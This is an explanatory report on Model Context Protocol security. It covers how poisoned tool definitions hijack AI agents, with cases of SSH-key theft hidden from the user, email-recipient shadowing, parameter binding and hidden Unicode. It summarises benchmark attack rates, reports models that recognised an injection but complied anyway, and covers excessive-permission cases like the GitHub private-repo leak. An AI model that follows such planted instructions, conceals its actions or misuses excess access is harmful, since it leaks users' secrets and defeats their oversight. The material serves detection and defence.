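# Detecting Tool Poisoning and Excessive Permissions in Tools Connected to AI Agents

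## How an agent connects to outside tools

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. The model only produces text, so to look up a fact, send an email or change a file, it relies on other software, called tools, to act on that text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the usual standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024 so that developers of AI applications would not have to write separate code for every outside service. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

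*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) explains that MCP splits the work between a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application the user opens, such as Claude Desktop. The server is a program that wraps an outside service and offers one or more tools. The client is a small component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. Many writers say "client" when they mean the whole application, so a paper that tests "seven clients" has usually tested seven hosts.

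The host can launch a local server as a process on the user's machine and exchange messages with it over standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs on someone else's machine and communicates over HTTP. Both kinds of server use JSON-RPC 2.0, a message format for calling a procedure by name and passing it arguments.

### One weather lookup, from start to finish

Suppose a user has added a weather server and asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The host already knows how to reach the server, because its address or launch command sits in the application's settings. (Of the 1,723 open-source applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, 85.2% keep this list in a file.) The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a tool definition for each tool it offers. Here is one, adapted from the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026),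 the specification's page on the subject:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "title": "Weather lookup",
  "description": "Returns the current weather for one place.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A city or a postal code"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
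}
```

The model calls a tool by its `name`. The name should be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, and the host then has to tell them apart. The `title` is for display. The `description` is free prose about what the tool does. The `inputSchema` lists the parameters, with a type and often a line of prose for each. A server may add icons, an `outputSchema` for the form of the result, and `annotations`, which are the server's own claims about how the tool behaves. None of these fields contains the code that will run or lists the files and accounts that code can reach.

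The host puts the tool's definition into the model's context, the text the model works from, along with the user's question. The model outputs a call to `get_weather` with "New York" as the location, and the client sends it to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a line of text, which in the specification's example reports 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that line to the context, and the model then writes its answer about the umbrella.

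Text from the server has entered the model's context twice, first as the tool's definition and then as its result. The definition was there before any tool ran, and ordinarily would have been there even if the user had asked about something else. A server can also notify the client that its tools have changed, and the client then fetches the list again, so the definition a user approved in March may not be the one in use in April.

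### What the model reads and what the user sees

The model receives the tool's full definition. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes clients that pass a tool's name, description and schema into the model's context without checking them. Five of the seven applications tested had no static validation of this text.

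The user sees less of this information. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that hosts ask for confirmation of each call by default and display the tool's name, parameters and result, sometimes hidden behind a click, but not its description. Huang and colleagues found that some applications, including Cline, show descriptions on a settings page when the user first adds a server, but not once the tools are running. In Claude Desktop and Cline, the approval dialog included every parameter, but the user had to scroll sideways to read a long value. For the umbrella question, the dialog would show little more than `get_weather` and "New York", so the user would not see an odd sentence in the description.

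Majeed and colleagues found that only 37.2% of applications hold a tool call until the user approves it, while 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and 20.0% have neither control. These are shares of GitHub projects, with a ten-star project counting as much as a famous one, and about a fifth of the sample consists of tools for developers who build or test AI systems, so the share of users who see a prompt could be quite different. Prompts also help only if users read them, and Huang and colleagues point to approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading.

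### Whose authority the server uses

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the application that launched it. The weather server only needs to make one kind of web request, but unless the host runs it in a sandbox, which restricts what code can access, it can also read any file the application can read. If the weather service requires an API key (a secret string that identifies a paying account), the server reads the key from its environment, the settings the host passes to it at launch.

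For remote servers, the protocol relies on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person sign in to one website with an account from another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the process. The client first sends a request without credentials, and the server refuses it, ideally naming the scopes it requires. A scope is a named access right such as `files:read`. The client then sends the user to an authorization server to sign in and consent, receives a token that carries those scopes, and attaches it to every later request. If a later operation needs another scope, such as `files:write`, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope, and the client can ask the user to approve a token with wider access. A server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on to other services.

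When the first refusal names no scope, the client requests every scope that the server advertises, which works against the other rules in this scheme. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose application cannot judge which rights a particular service needs, and that the user can still decide on the consent screen. But their own list of common mistakes starts with servers that advertise every scope they have. If a server makes this mistake, a client that follows the rule will request all of those scopes.

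Many servers do not get as far as OAuth. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, located 7,973 live remote servers and sorted them by the credentials they demand:

| Credential demanded | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

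Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave any caller access to more than 5,000 customer records. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited a different set of 414 internet-facing servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with roughly 70% in the larger study. The difference probably comes from how each team found its servers.

The server often also holds its own credentials. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test from end to end, 81 connected to another platform. The user's token gives access to such a server, which then uses its own authorization to access the other platform.

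### Three terms from computer security

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs. The authorization pages apply this rule to scopes, and an excessive permission violates it.

*Why MCP security is different* roughly defines a confused deputy as a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into misusing that authority on their behalf. The official security guidance applies the term to a narrower case, in which a server logs in to an outside service under a single identity and an attacker exploits consent that a user gave earlier. The wider meaning fits agents well. An agent that can read a mailbox and forwards the mail because it followed instructions in a stranger's text is a confused deputy, even if all its access tokens are valid.

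In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool definition. A model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text. In a March post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page, an email or a calendar entry.

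### Where servers come from

Anyone can publish a server. In December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers, and Huang and colleagues cite over 18,000 listings on one marketplace, MCP Market. Like other open-source code, the code for local servers is mostly hosted on GitHub or in package registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). To use a remote server, the user needs only its address and never sees the code.

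The Model Context Protocol (2025) project also opened an official registry as a preview in September 2025. The registry stores descriptions of servers, while package registries host the code. Before listing a server, it checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but this does not establish whether the server's tool definitions are honest. According to the Model Context Protocol registry documentation, package registries and downstream marketplaces are responsible for security scanning, and applications should get their listings from the marketplaces. One of the registry's maintainers told the security company Socket in 2025 that countermeasures against tool poisoning would wait for later versions.

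### The specification at the end of 2026

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that it had set up with Block and OpenAI (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The maintainers kept their existing way of making decisions.

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, its fifth, dates from 28 July 2026. Its largest change was to abolish the opening handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Every request now carries its own protocol version and client details, and a client may ask about a server's capabilities in advance but need not. The new rules on tool lists matter more for detection. A server must not vary its list from one connection to the next, and it must state how long a client may cache the list. In principle, a scanner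 and a user with the same access rights should therefore see the same tool definitions at a given moment. However, a hostile server can ignore these rules, and even an honest one may change its list over time or tailor it to the caller's scopes.

Each revision of MCP has tightened its authorization rules. According to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), the protocol had none at launch, added an OAuth framework in March 2025 and protection against the reuse of tokens across services that June, and adopted stricter rules on client registration in the two revisions since. Authorization is still optional. HTTP servers that support it should follow the OAuth rules, but "should" in a specification means a strong recommendation rather than a requirement.

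Clients must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Four annotations are yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a server omits them, the client should assume the riskiest answer for each. The maintainers acknowledge that a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, and they recommend sandboxing or network controls to anyone who needs a guarantee. As of March 2026, they knew of no application that showed annotations in its approval prompts.

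This warning on the *Tools* page covers annotations but does not mention the `description` field, which has the most room for instructions to the model. The overview of the previous revision was broader, covering "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", and required hosts to get the user's consent before any call. In the same passage, the Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers acknowledged that the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles, so the checking falls to applications and separate detectors.

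### How to score a detector

Researchers often report four numbers for such detectors, all calculated from one table of counts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tool definitions, 20 are poisoned.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of real problems that the detector finds, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 18 of 67, or 27%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.41. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

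Precision depends on the share of definitions that are poisoned as well as on the detector. If half of the 1,000 definitions were poisoned, the same recall and false positive rate would produce 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of about 95%.

Majeed and colleagues used a language model to sort GitHub projects and find the applications they studied. They first tested it on a small set of 68 projects that they had labelled by hand. It found 19 of the 21 real applications and raised no false alarms, for a precision of 1.000, a recall of 0.905 and an F1 of 0.950. They later checked 30 of the 1,727 projects it had selected from the full collection and found one error.

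## How instructions in a tool definition take over an agent

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published by the agent-security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool's code only did addition, but its definition included a third parameter for free text. The description instructed the model to read Cursor's MCP settings and the user's SSH keys (files that let a developer log in to other machines) and copy them into that parameter. It also instructed the model to hide this from the user and talk about arithmetic instead. When the researchers asked for a sum, the agent sent the files to the server along with the two numbers.

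Cursor asked for confirmation before the call, but the dialog showed only a simplified summary of the arguments, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected an agent to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all email to a different address. When the researchers asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent never mentioned the change in its replies, so it was visible only in the recipient field of the call to the trusted email tool.

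### The poisoned tool can stay idle

The email experiment worked without the agent calling the malicious tool. To see why, suppose the user who asked about an umbrella has since added a mail server and a unit converter, and the converter's description contains a rule about email.

1. When the application starts, its clients fetch the tool lists of all three servers, and the host puts every definition into the model's context.
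2. The user asks the agent to email a colleague about lunch.
3. The model composes a call from everything in its context, which includes the request, the mail tool's own description and the converter's rule. It has no reliable way to tell that a unit converter has no business making rules about email.
4. If the model follows the rule, it outputs a call to the genuine mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient.
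5. The mail server receives a well-formed request with a valid token and sends the message.

The converter's server plays no part after the first step, and its code never runs, so someone who inspects the code or monitors the server will find an ordinary unit converter. If the application asks for approval, its dialog will name the mail tool, which the user trusts and expects. Beretta, Carlock and Pease give a similar example in *MCP Tools*, in which the description of a daily quotation tool adds a hidden fee to payments made through another tool. To catch such an attack, a detector has to check the definition before it reaches the model or compare each call to a legitimate tool with what the user asked for.

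### How often it worked on the models of 2025

Invariant Labs had shown that the attack was possible in one application. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large benchmark for it, using 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools. Each of its 1,348 test cases pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. Language models drafted the cases from examples, and the researchers checked by hand that one of the server's real tools could carry out the malicious action. For each case, they put the poisoned definition into the model's context next to the server's real definitions, gave the model the request and recorded the calls it produced.

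The cases follow three patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike tool | The poisoned tool offers something common, such as the time. When the user asks for that, its description diverts the model to another tool, for example one that reads a private file. | 224 | 36.7% |
| Background rule | The poisoned tool poses as a system process, such as a security check. Its description demands an extra action whenever the user asks for something related, such as a new file. | 548 | 26.7% |
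| Altered parameter | The model makes the call the user wanted, but a rule in an unrelated tool's description changes one of the values, such as the recipient of an email. | 725 | 46.7% |

(These counts add up to 1,497 rather than 1,348, a discrepancy in the paper itself.)

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model called one of the server's real tools to do the damage. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure, reasoning that it is easier to notice. These cases made up 18.9% of the failures, so the success rates understate how often the planted text influenced a model. However, the researchers looked at the calls a model proposed and did not check whether they caused harm.

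Wang and colleagues suggest that altering parameters worked best because the call itself matches the user's intention and only one value is wrong. This also makes the attack hard for a person to spot.

Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid runs on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%) and Phi-4 (70.2%). The lowest rate was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off, which means it answers without first writing out intermediate steps.

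Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence on reasoning is strong. All four sizes of Qwen3 were more vulnerable with reasoning on, and Qwen3-8b went from 14.0% to 41.8%. Their evidence on size is much weaker, since Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8b with reasoning on or off, and the largest Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than the 32b version.

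The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the planted text, so the user would have received no warning that a connected server was hostile.

The researchers also tried opening the planted text with stock phrases from older prompt injections, such as a demand to disregard earlier instructions. This raised the average attack success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. A rule that searches for such phrases would therefore miss poisoned definitions that omit them and work nearly as well.

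### Why text written for tool outputs failed in definitions

Most earlier research on prompt injection through tools placed the attacker's text in a tool's output, such as a product review that the agent fetches. Wang and colleagues moved texts of this kind from an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, into tool definitions. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, the InjecAgent texts succeeded in 0.1% of runs, compared with 41.8% for the texts written for MCPTox. With reasoning off, the rates were 0.0% and 14.0%.

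According to the researchers, a model can mistake a bare command in a tool's output for the next step of the task, because the output is the latest thing in the context when the model decides what to do next. In a definition, the same command is one line among many tool descriptions, and nothing indicates when to carry it out. The poisoned definitions that worked specified when to take the action and gave a plausible reason for it, whereas the InjecAgent texts contained only the action.

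This is a hypothesis, and the experiment covered only one model. The experiment also doesn't show whether the position of the text or the missing occasion did more to stop the attack. Testing that would require adding an occasion to the InjecAgent texts and rerunning them from the same position in the context.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that web pages offer to agents, provides some indirect evidence that an early position does not in itself make an attack less effective. When the poisoned tool appeared after sensitive data had entered the context rather than before, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 62% in one condition and from 38% to 12% in another. The missing occasion is therefore the more likely cause, though the two studies used different attacks.

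Examples of output injection are a poor guide to detecting poisoned definitions. A detector tuned on them may catch bare commands reliably and still miss a calmly worded sentence about what must happen before every file operation.

### Measurements on models of 2026

The models in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier. Between 22 and 24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models, several of them much newer. They ran each model through 45 attack scenarios in each of 12 agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 gave a valid result. With no defences added, the attack succeeded in 2,113 of those (22.9%).

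Each agent had a legitimate server with five tools for files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned definitions, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server acted as the attacker's server and logged everything it received. Unlike in MCPTox, the frameworks executed the tool calls.

The secret verifiably reached the attacker's web server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the valid ones. This is a lower bound on the harm, because in 1,067 of the other successful runs the model called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but forwarded nothing. A real attacker would have received whatever the model put into that call.

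The models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Refusals had also become common in at least one model. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 223 times in 530 runs, each time explicitly referring to the poisoned description. But recognising an attack does not always stop a model from carrying it out. In 4 of the 10 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

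Anthropic's newest models in this study are both more capable and far more resistant than their predecessors, so the MCPTox finding that more capable models are more vulnerable does not hold for them. But newer models are not always more resistant. Mistral Large 2 had a rate of 21.6%, half that of its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each company has invested in training its models to resist such attacks. They also note that their scenarios are based on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar text in training. A rate of 0.4% on known attacks may not carry over to new ones.

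The two averages, 36.5% and 22.9%, don't measure progress because the studies used different scenarios and criteria for success. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in one study and 3.6% in the other. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not test how well each model completed ordinary tasks without poisoning, so a model that rarely managed a tool call through these frameworks would have looked resistant.

### Variants that a detector has to cover

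So far the planted text has mostly been a sentence in the `description` field, as in 26 of the 45 scenarios in the 2026 study. Other fields work too. Text in a tool's annotations succeeded in 24.3% of runs. Parameter binding, Shaikh and Montaruli's term for a form of argument injection, had the highest success rate of any class, at 51.9%. That agrees with the MCPTox result on altered parameters, although the run counts imply that the annotation and parameter binding classes had only one scenario each.

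Beretta and colleagues note that a parameter's name can be enough to manipulate an agent, even without an instruction. If the name implies that the tool expects a summary of the user's environment, a helpful model may fill the parameter with file contents or chat history. A detector that looks only for commands would miss this.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists tool descriptions that claim a tool is preferred or more secure so that the model picks it over a legitimate rival. Such descriptions are hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing. In the 2026 study, scenarios with planted text in Chinese or German, phrased as a compliance requirement, succeeded in 66.0% of runs. The phrasing may have contributed as much as the language, but a detector that reads only English would be at a clear disadvantage.

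In shadowing, a tool description on one server contains instructions that affect a tool on another. A scanner that examines only the malicious server can still detect that a description contains rules for tools the server does not offer, but not whether the user has those tools or how much damage the rules could do.

Malicious instructions are harder to detect when they are split across several tool definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli include split instructions in their classification of attacks. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes a related case in which one tool stores an API key in a variable and another reads it, though neither looks malicious on its own. A detector needs all the definitions that will share a context. A marketplace that reviews servers one at a time does not have all these definitions, because it does not know what else each user has installed.

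Definitions can also contain characters that the model receives but the screen does not display. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that MCP does not require the approval view to match what the model receives. It is unclear whether models act on such text. In the 2026 cross-framework study, an attack scenario in a class labeled Unicode encoding failed in all 209 valid runs. Even so, checking for invisible characters takes little effort, and a tool description seldom has a legitimate use for a long sequence of them.

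Any of these variants can also arrive after the user has approved a harmless definition, in a rug pull.

### What frameworks and applications check

Tool definitions pass through a framework or an application before they reach the model, and either could inspect them. Shaikh and Montaruli read the source code of the frameworks they tested and found none that deliberately checks descriptions for planted instructions or compares a definition with an earlier version. They tested 12 configurations, including OpenAI's API without a framework as a baseline. Nine of the 12 had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%.

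The other three frameworks differed for reasons unrelated to any check of the text. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call the attack needed, even when the model requested it. The rate rose to 34.4% in smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code.

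The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's developers replied that their library should pass information on unchanged and "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The maintainers of MCP's software kit answered a report on rug pulls by pointing to the host's review of tool calls. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, argued that users are supposed to connect only to servers they trust.

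That last argument has some force for an unsandboxed local server, which can read the user's files itself and has little need to trick a model into doing so. It is much weaker for a remote server, which can get the contents of the user's files or mailbox only if the agent sends them. A poisoned definition that makes the agent send them gives the attacker access that the server didn't have.

Applications have more opportunities to intervene, since they control what the user sees. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested four poisoned tools on seven applications. The tools tried to read private files, log the user's activity, disguise a link and run a downloaded script. Of the 28 combinations, the researchers rated 16 as safe, 7 as partly successful attacks and 5 as fully successful attacks. Four of the fully successful attacks were on Cursor and one was on Cline.

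Only Cline and Gemini CLI had even partial static validation, and most of the protection came from elsewhere. Cline recognised an injection pattern and warned the user, whereas in Claude Desktop the model itself refused. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that the attack could not produce a clickable link.

Huang and colleagues argue from these results that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. The test cannot establish that, because most of the applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 while Cursor, which did worst, ran on its default selection of several models. The larger study from 2026 held the model constant and found a median spread of 10.2 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks, with a maximum of 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The surrounding software therefore matters,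 but its effect is usually smaller than the gap of nearly 50 points between the best and worst models. The file-reading test also used almost the same text that Invariant Labs had published seven months earlier, which gave companies time to prepare for it.

If the model follows the planted text, the last chance to stop the attack is the user's approval, and many applications never ask for it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and developer toolkits. By default, 32 of them (16 of the 25 applications and all 16 toolkits) had no approval step for an ordinary tool call. Only 7 asked before ordinary calls, among them VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. The researchers assumed honest servers, so their survey doesn't show how common poisoning is, but a call with an altered recipient would be handled like any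 other.

Yao and colleagues list Cline among the applications without a default approval step, although Huang and colleagues had seen an approval dialog there in 2025; the versions or settings may have differed. Closed-source products appear to require approval more often. When Yao and colleagues added seven of them, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, using the products' documentation, the share of pairs of applications and destructive tools with no enforced approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%.

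An approval step works when someone uses it. In live tests of Crush and Codex CLI, a dialog appeared before the call reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the deletion. If an attack alters a parameter, though, the user has to notice one wrong value in a call to the right tool. Huang and colleagues rated the display of parameters as high only for Cline, and as low for Cursor and Langflow.

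## What counts as an excessive permission

An agent that follows planted text can still do only what its tools and credentials allow. For example, it can't divert an email without a tool that can send mail, or steal an SSH key without one that can read the file. A permission is excessive if the agent holds it but the task does not need it. If G is the set of actions the agent can take and R is the set its task requires, the excess is G \ R, the actions in G that are not in R.

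The usual example is a mail summariser. It appears in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. (OWASP is an open community that publishes guidance on software security.) A developer connects an assistant to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but the chosen plugin can also send messages. *MCP-38* has a version of the same case that can delete them too:

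- G = {read, send, delete}
- R = {read}
- G \ R = {send, delete}

An incoming email with hidden instructions could make this assistant search the mailbox and forward what it finds to a stranger. Without permission to send email, the assistant could still write a misleading summary of the messages, but it could not use the mail tool to forward them.

If a required permission is missing, the task fails and somebody fixes it. An extra permission causes no error, so it can go unnoticed for years.

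OWASP also lists excessive autonomy, meaning the agent can take serious actions without anyone's approval. Requiring the user to press "send" makes a send permission less dangerous but doesn't remove it. Excessive agency rose from sixth in the 2025 list to third in the 2026 edition, for which OWASP (2026) compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents.

### Five layers

"What the agent can do" depends on several layers of software, and each can hold more power than the task needs.

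| Layer | What it determines | Possible excess in the mail summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Which tools the server offers the model | A tool for deleting messages |
| Code | Which operations the server's program can perform | A routine that runs shell commands |
| Credential | Which requests the mail service accepts | A token with a scope for sending mail |
| Process | Which files and networks the operating system opens to the program | Access to the user's whole home folder |
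| Session | What all the loaded tools can do together | A web tool that could post the mail elsewhere |

If the server is honest, an agent can delete a message only if the server offers a function for it, the server's code can make the request, and the token permits it. Removing deletion from any one of these layers prevents a misled agent from deleting messages. An attacker who takes over the server can add new code and use everything the token and the process allow, so limiting the list of tools does not protect against this attack.

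Some functions grant excessive permissions because they are too open-ended. OWASP gives the example of an application that only needs to write a file but does so with a tool that runs shell commands. The model can then use any other command the process is allowed to run. Similarly, a database tool that accepts any query lets the model do anything the database account is permitted to do.

OAuth scopes can limit what a credential gives access to, but most of the remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found do not use OAuth. Some servers also use one powerful account for all users. In another of OWASP's examples, a tool for reading the current user's documents logs in with an account that can open every user's files.

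The process layer is often unrestricted on a user's own machine because local servers seldom run in a sandbox. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, contrast these servers with phone apps, which run in isolation and need permission for sensitive actions.

At the session layer, permissions can be excessive even if each tool has only those it needs. A calendar reader and a tool for posting to the web may both be reasonable, but an agent that has both can publish the calendar (a simple tool chain). As *MCP-38* points out, someone who manipulates the agent gains the combined permissions of all the loaded tools.

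Excessive permissions can also build up over time. *MCP-38* describes a GitHub server that starts with read access and gains write access for a new feature. The developers later remove the feature but leave the write access in place.

### How an honest tool can cause harm

A tool with excessive permissions is dangerous even if its developer is honest and its definition is clean. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server.

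1. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through the server.
2. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one that contained instructions for an agent.
3. In the role of the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in the public repository.
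4. The agent read the planted issue and followed it. It fetched data from the private repositories and put the data into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository.

Anyone could then read the user's salary, plan to move to South America and private repository names. Claude Desktop's approval prompts may not prevent this because, as Invariant Labs notes, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

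The request required read access to the issues of one public repository. The agent could also read private repositories and open pull requests, and the attack used both. If the user had asked the agent to fix a bug, opening a pull request would have been part of the task, and only the access to private repositories would have been excessive. Removing that access would still have prevented the attacker from stealing private data from GitHub.

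Invariant Labs called this an architectural problem that GitHub could not solve by changing the server alone. It recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and offered a product that could limit each session to one repository. That limit would have blocked the leak, but it would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks one common kind of leak, but it would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move abroad in the demonstration, because neither is a credential.

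Excessive permissions can also allow data to be destroyed. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, connected a server meant only for reports to a database account with administrative rights. An ordinary reporting query worked as intended. Hostile text in the agent's context then led to a command to delete a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database carried it out. The audit log recorded an administrative operation by a valid account, because the database had no information that the server was meant only for reports.

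Excessive permissions can lead to harm even without an attacker. OWASP lists model errors and badly written prompts among the triggers, and *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites agents that deleted live databases by mistake.

### What a task requires

R is easy to state for a mail summariser because the tool has one job. A general assistant may summarise mail in the morning and answer it in the afternoon. The permissions it needs change with each request, while those it has usually stay the same. Li and colleagues argue that this makes limits harder to set in advance for general assistants than for phone apps, which have well-defined uses.

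What counts as excessive also depends on whether R describes the server's purpose or the current request. GitHub's server is meant to let agents work with repositories, including private ones, so its access fits its purpose. But an agent answering a question about the open issues in a Pacman game doesn't need most of that access. Someone reviewing a server before installation can compare its permissions only with its purpose, because the requests aren't known yet.

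MCP lets clients request more scopes as needed, which helps when a task changes, but this depends on knowing the smallest sufficient scope at each step.

### When there is no single smallest grant

Even a fixed task can have several smallest sets of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Google's and Microsoft's published tables of the permissions, or scopes, that authorise each operation of their services. Google's tables cover 517 programming interfaces and 23,852 operations. For 46% of those operations that require a scope, any one of several scopes is enough.

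Xu's definitions make the idea of "smallest" precise:

- A task T is a set of operations.
- A grant F is a set of scopes. Its footprint A(F) contains every operation that those scopes allow.
- F is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F), which means that the footprint covers the whole task.
- A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own.

Two minimal grants can have footprints that overlap without either containing the other. Both cover the task, and each allows something that the other does not. Reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, is one such task. Either of these scopes is enough:

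| Scope | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The `bigquery` scope has a narrower reach than the read-only scope but more power to make changes. Xu infers changes from the type of web request, which may explain why the read-only scope appears able to make any. The safer choice depends on whether the user worries more about a leak or about damage.

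Other cases are easier to judge. To list a user's Google Analytics accounts, an agent can use `analytics.readonly`, which allows 73 operations across three services, or `analytics.edit`, which allows 148 across two. Neither set of operations contains the other, but most people would readily choose the read-only scope.

Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 and related services, has separate tables for three kinds of access. Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in these tables and counted how many tasks had no unique smallest grant.

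| Source of tasks | Tasks | Share without a unique smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Google, by resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, on behalf of a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |

Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes for each service. The tasks come from the tables rather than from records of use, so the rates describe permission catalogues. In their daily work, agents might run into the problem more often or hardly at all.

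Where the problem does occur, the choice of minimal grant can greatly change the number of operations allowed. One minimal grant for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel allows 6 operations, and another allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the minimal grants range from 248 operations to 12,247.

A single risk score often hides these differences. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. In the two larger Graph groups, it gives both permissions the same rating in 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs that cannot be ranked by footprint. In one pair, both permissions are rated 4, but one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the other reaches 11.

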